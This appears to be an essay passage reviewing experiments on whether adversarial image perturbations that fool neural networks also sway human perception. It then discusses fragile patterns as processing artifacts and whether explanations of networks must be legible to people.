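In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by flashing noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had changed pixel values in some of the pictures by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, enough to notice but not enough to alter what people see when they have time to look. They optimized the changes to fool ten networks at once, after blurring each picture much as the eye does.

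People made more mistakes with these pictures than with unaltered ones. To check whether the changes just made the pictures harder to see, the researchers added the same changes upside down, which had much less effect. They also showed pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. People chose the intended class significantly more than half the time, so the changes pushed them towards that class.

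The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the altered pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped changes. The rate was still somewhat higher with unlimited time (13.5 against 8.9 percent), so the changes may also have hidden useful details.

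Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that adversarial changes sometimes look more meaningful when they are optimized to work from more viewpoints or on more networks. For example, an image of a cat altered to pass for a computer from many angles seemed to contain parts of a computer. This would support the transformation test, since it suggests that robust patterns are closer to what people use.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) made a similar conjecture. They proposed that an adversarial pattern will tend to look to people like its target class if it is visible, survives transformations, and fools several networks that are as accurate as people. They showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess the network's label. In one experiment with 48 labels to choose from, 88 percent of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

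Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average, so the original analysis counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one match. By this measure, about 45 percent of participants would be counted as agreeing with the network even if everyone guessed at random. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead.

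| Images | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial patterns, network's label against a random one | 74% | 50% |
| The same patterns, network's first choice against its second | 62% | 50% |
| The same patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images resembling television static | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 73% | 50% |
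| Objects altered to fool a network from many viewpoints | 60% | 50% |

The objects in the last row come from Athalye and colleagues. People guessed the network's label for them only slightly more often than chance would predict, and less often than they did for the patches of noise. The two sets of images differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison, but the result gives little support to the idea that surviving transformations makes a pattern recognizable to people.

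Dujmović and colleagues then showed that people's agreement with the network depends heavily on which other labels they are offered. For ten of the artificial patterns, people chose the network's label from four options 49.8 percent of the time when the other three were random. When the other options shared an obvious colour or shape with the image, agreement fell to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected by chance. For images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks, it fell slightly below chance. Fooling many networks was therefore not enough to make these images look like their target class, although the researchers had chosen the alternatives to be difficult.

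Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to choose a label for every image, so its answer may mean only "this looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list". That could explain some of the strange answers, but not why the networks were more than 99 percent confident in them.

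The 2023 experiments used much smaller changes and no time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In three experiments with almost 400 participants each, people's choices matched the networks' outputs 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Each design had a weakness. In one, the altered picture might have looked more like a cat because it was sharper. In another, the preferred picture was also more distorted. The third asked odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, but people's choices changed with the question, which ruled out a general preference for one picture.

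Even changes of 2 steps out of 255 had a reliable effect. In the third design, people chose the intended picture 52 percent of the time, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3 percent of the time. The network's margin above the 50 percent expected by chance was about 18 times as large as people's.

Nobody had trained these people on the networks' perturbations, so some of the patterns must resemble things human vision already responds to. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. This fits the view that some perturbations contain useful non-robust features. But the researchers made the perturbations with groups of networks, which favours patterns networks share, so the results don't apply to quirks like those Nakkiran isolated. A weak influence on a forced choice also doesn't mean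 that people normally use these patterns to recognize a cat.

### Artifacts that carry information

Buckner argues that fragile patterns may be by-products of processing, like lens flare, so researchers should not have to choose between treating them as noise and treating them as real properties of the world. Such by-products can inform people who know where they come from and mislead others.

The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A listener who understands the Doppler effect can use the shift to work out the train's speed, while a naive listener might conclude that the horn has changed. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a sum of waves approximates a signal that jumps suddenly, it overshoots by about 9 percent of the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. In a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot can help show when the beat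 occurs, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage would give the wrong value.

Fragile patterns in a network could be similar. They may help predict a label only because of how the network processes images, and the prediction may fail in circumstances that nobody can anticipate without knowing the cause. The same reasoning applies to the camera grid in the heron example, although it comes from a different instrument. People may take the grid for evidence of a heron until they learn its origin. They can then use it to identify the camera and predict that the network will make mistakes with pictures of ducks from that camera.

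Buckner connects this to a puzzle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far has been green, but it has also been "grue", meaning green if first seen before some future date and blue otherwise. Goodman asked why we should expect emeralds first seen after that date to be green rather than grue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that usually picks out useful properties. Choosing transformations that people can ignore relies on the same sense. But Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow it, and a network may have found predictive patterns that evolution never prepared us for.

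To tell artifacts from patterns in the data, Buckner recommends classifying fragile patterns and finding out which network designs and settings produce each kind. Researchers have already done this for the checkerboard patterns in generated images, which they can now predict and reduce. Buckner also suggests analysing the same data with very different methods, since a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artifact of any one method. But it is hard to know what to vary. Five networks with the same design and training, for example, may all share an artifact of that design.

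### Does an explanation have to be legible?

The best argument for requiring legibility is that correctness alone doesn't make something an explanation. Browne and Swift (2020) observe that adversarial examples have the same form as *counterfactual explanations*, which describe the smallest change to an input that would alter the system's answer.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. "You would have got the loan if your income had been 3,000 higher" is a useful explanation. A list of tiny changes to forty entries on the form may describe the model just as correctly, but the applicant learns nothing from it. Browne and Swift conclude that the two explanations differ in what the changes mean, and that explaining deep networks satisfactorily will require ways to interpret what their hidden layers represent. On this view, a transformation test that removes meaningless patterns brings us closer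 to an explanation.

But if people accept only patterns they can recognize, they may end up with a false account of the network. In the experiment with the extra pixel, the network gets most of the digits wrong without that pixel. Anyone who accepted a picture of a digit as the explanation, because it was legible, would expect the network to keep working. An engineer deciding whether to rely on the network needs to know about the pixel, however meaningless it looks.

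This second argument seems stronger when the question is what the network uses, because removing the pixel tests that without relying on anyone's perception. The demand for legibility is also reasonable, but it applies to the description of a pattern rather than to the pattern itself. "The network reads the digit from the position of one pixel" is clear even to someone who would never have noticed the pixel. A birdwatcher who can't see the camera grid can still understand that the network mistakes one camera's pictures for herons. To write such a description, a researcher has to find out where a pattern comes from and how much it changes the network's answers, and an optimized image alone can't establish either.
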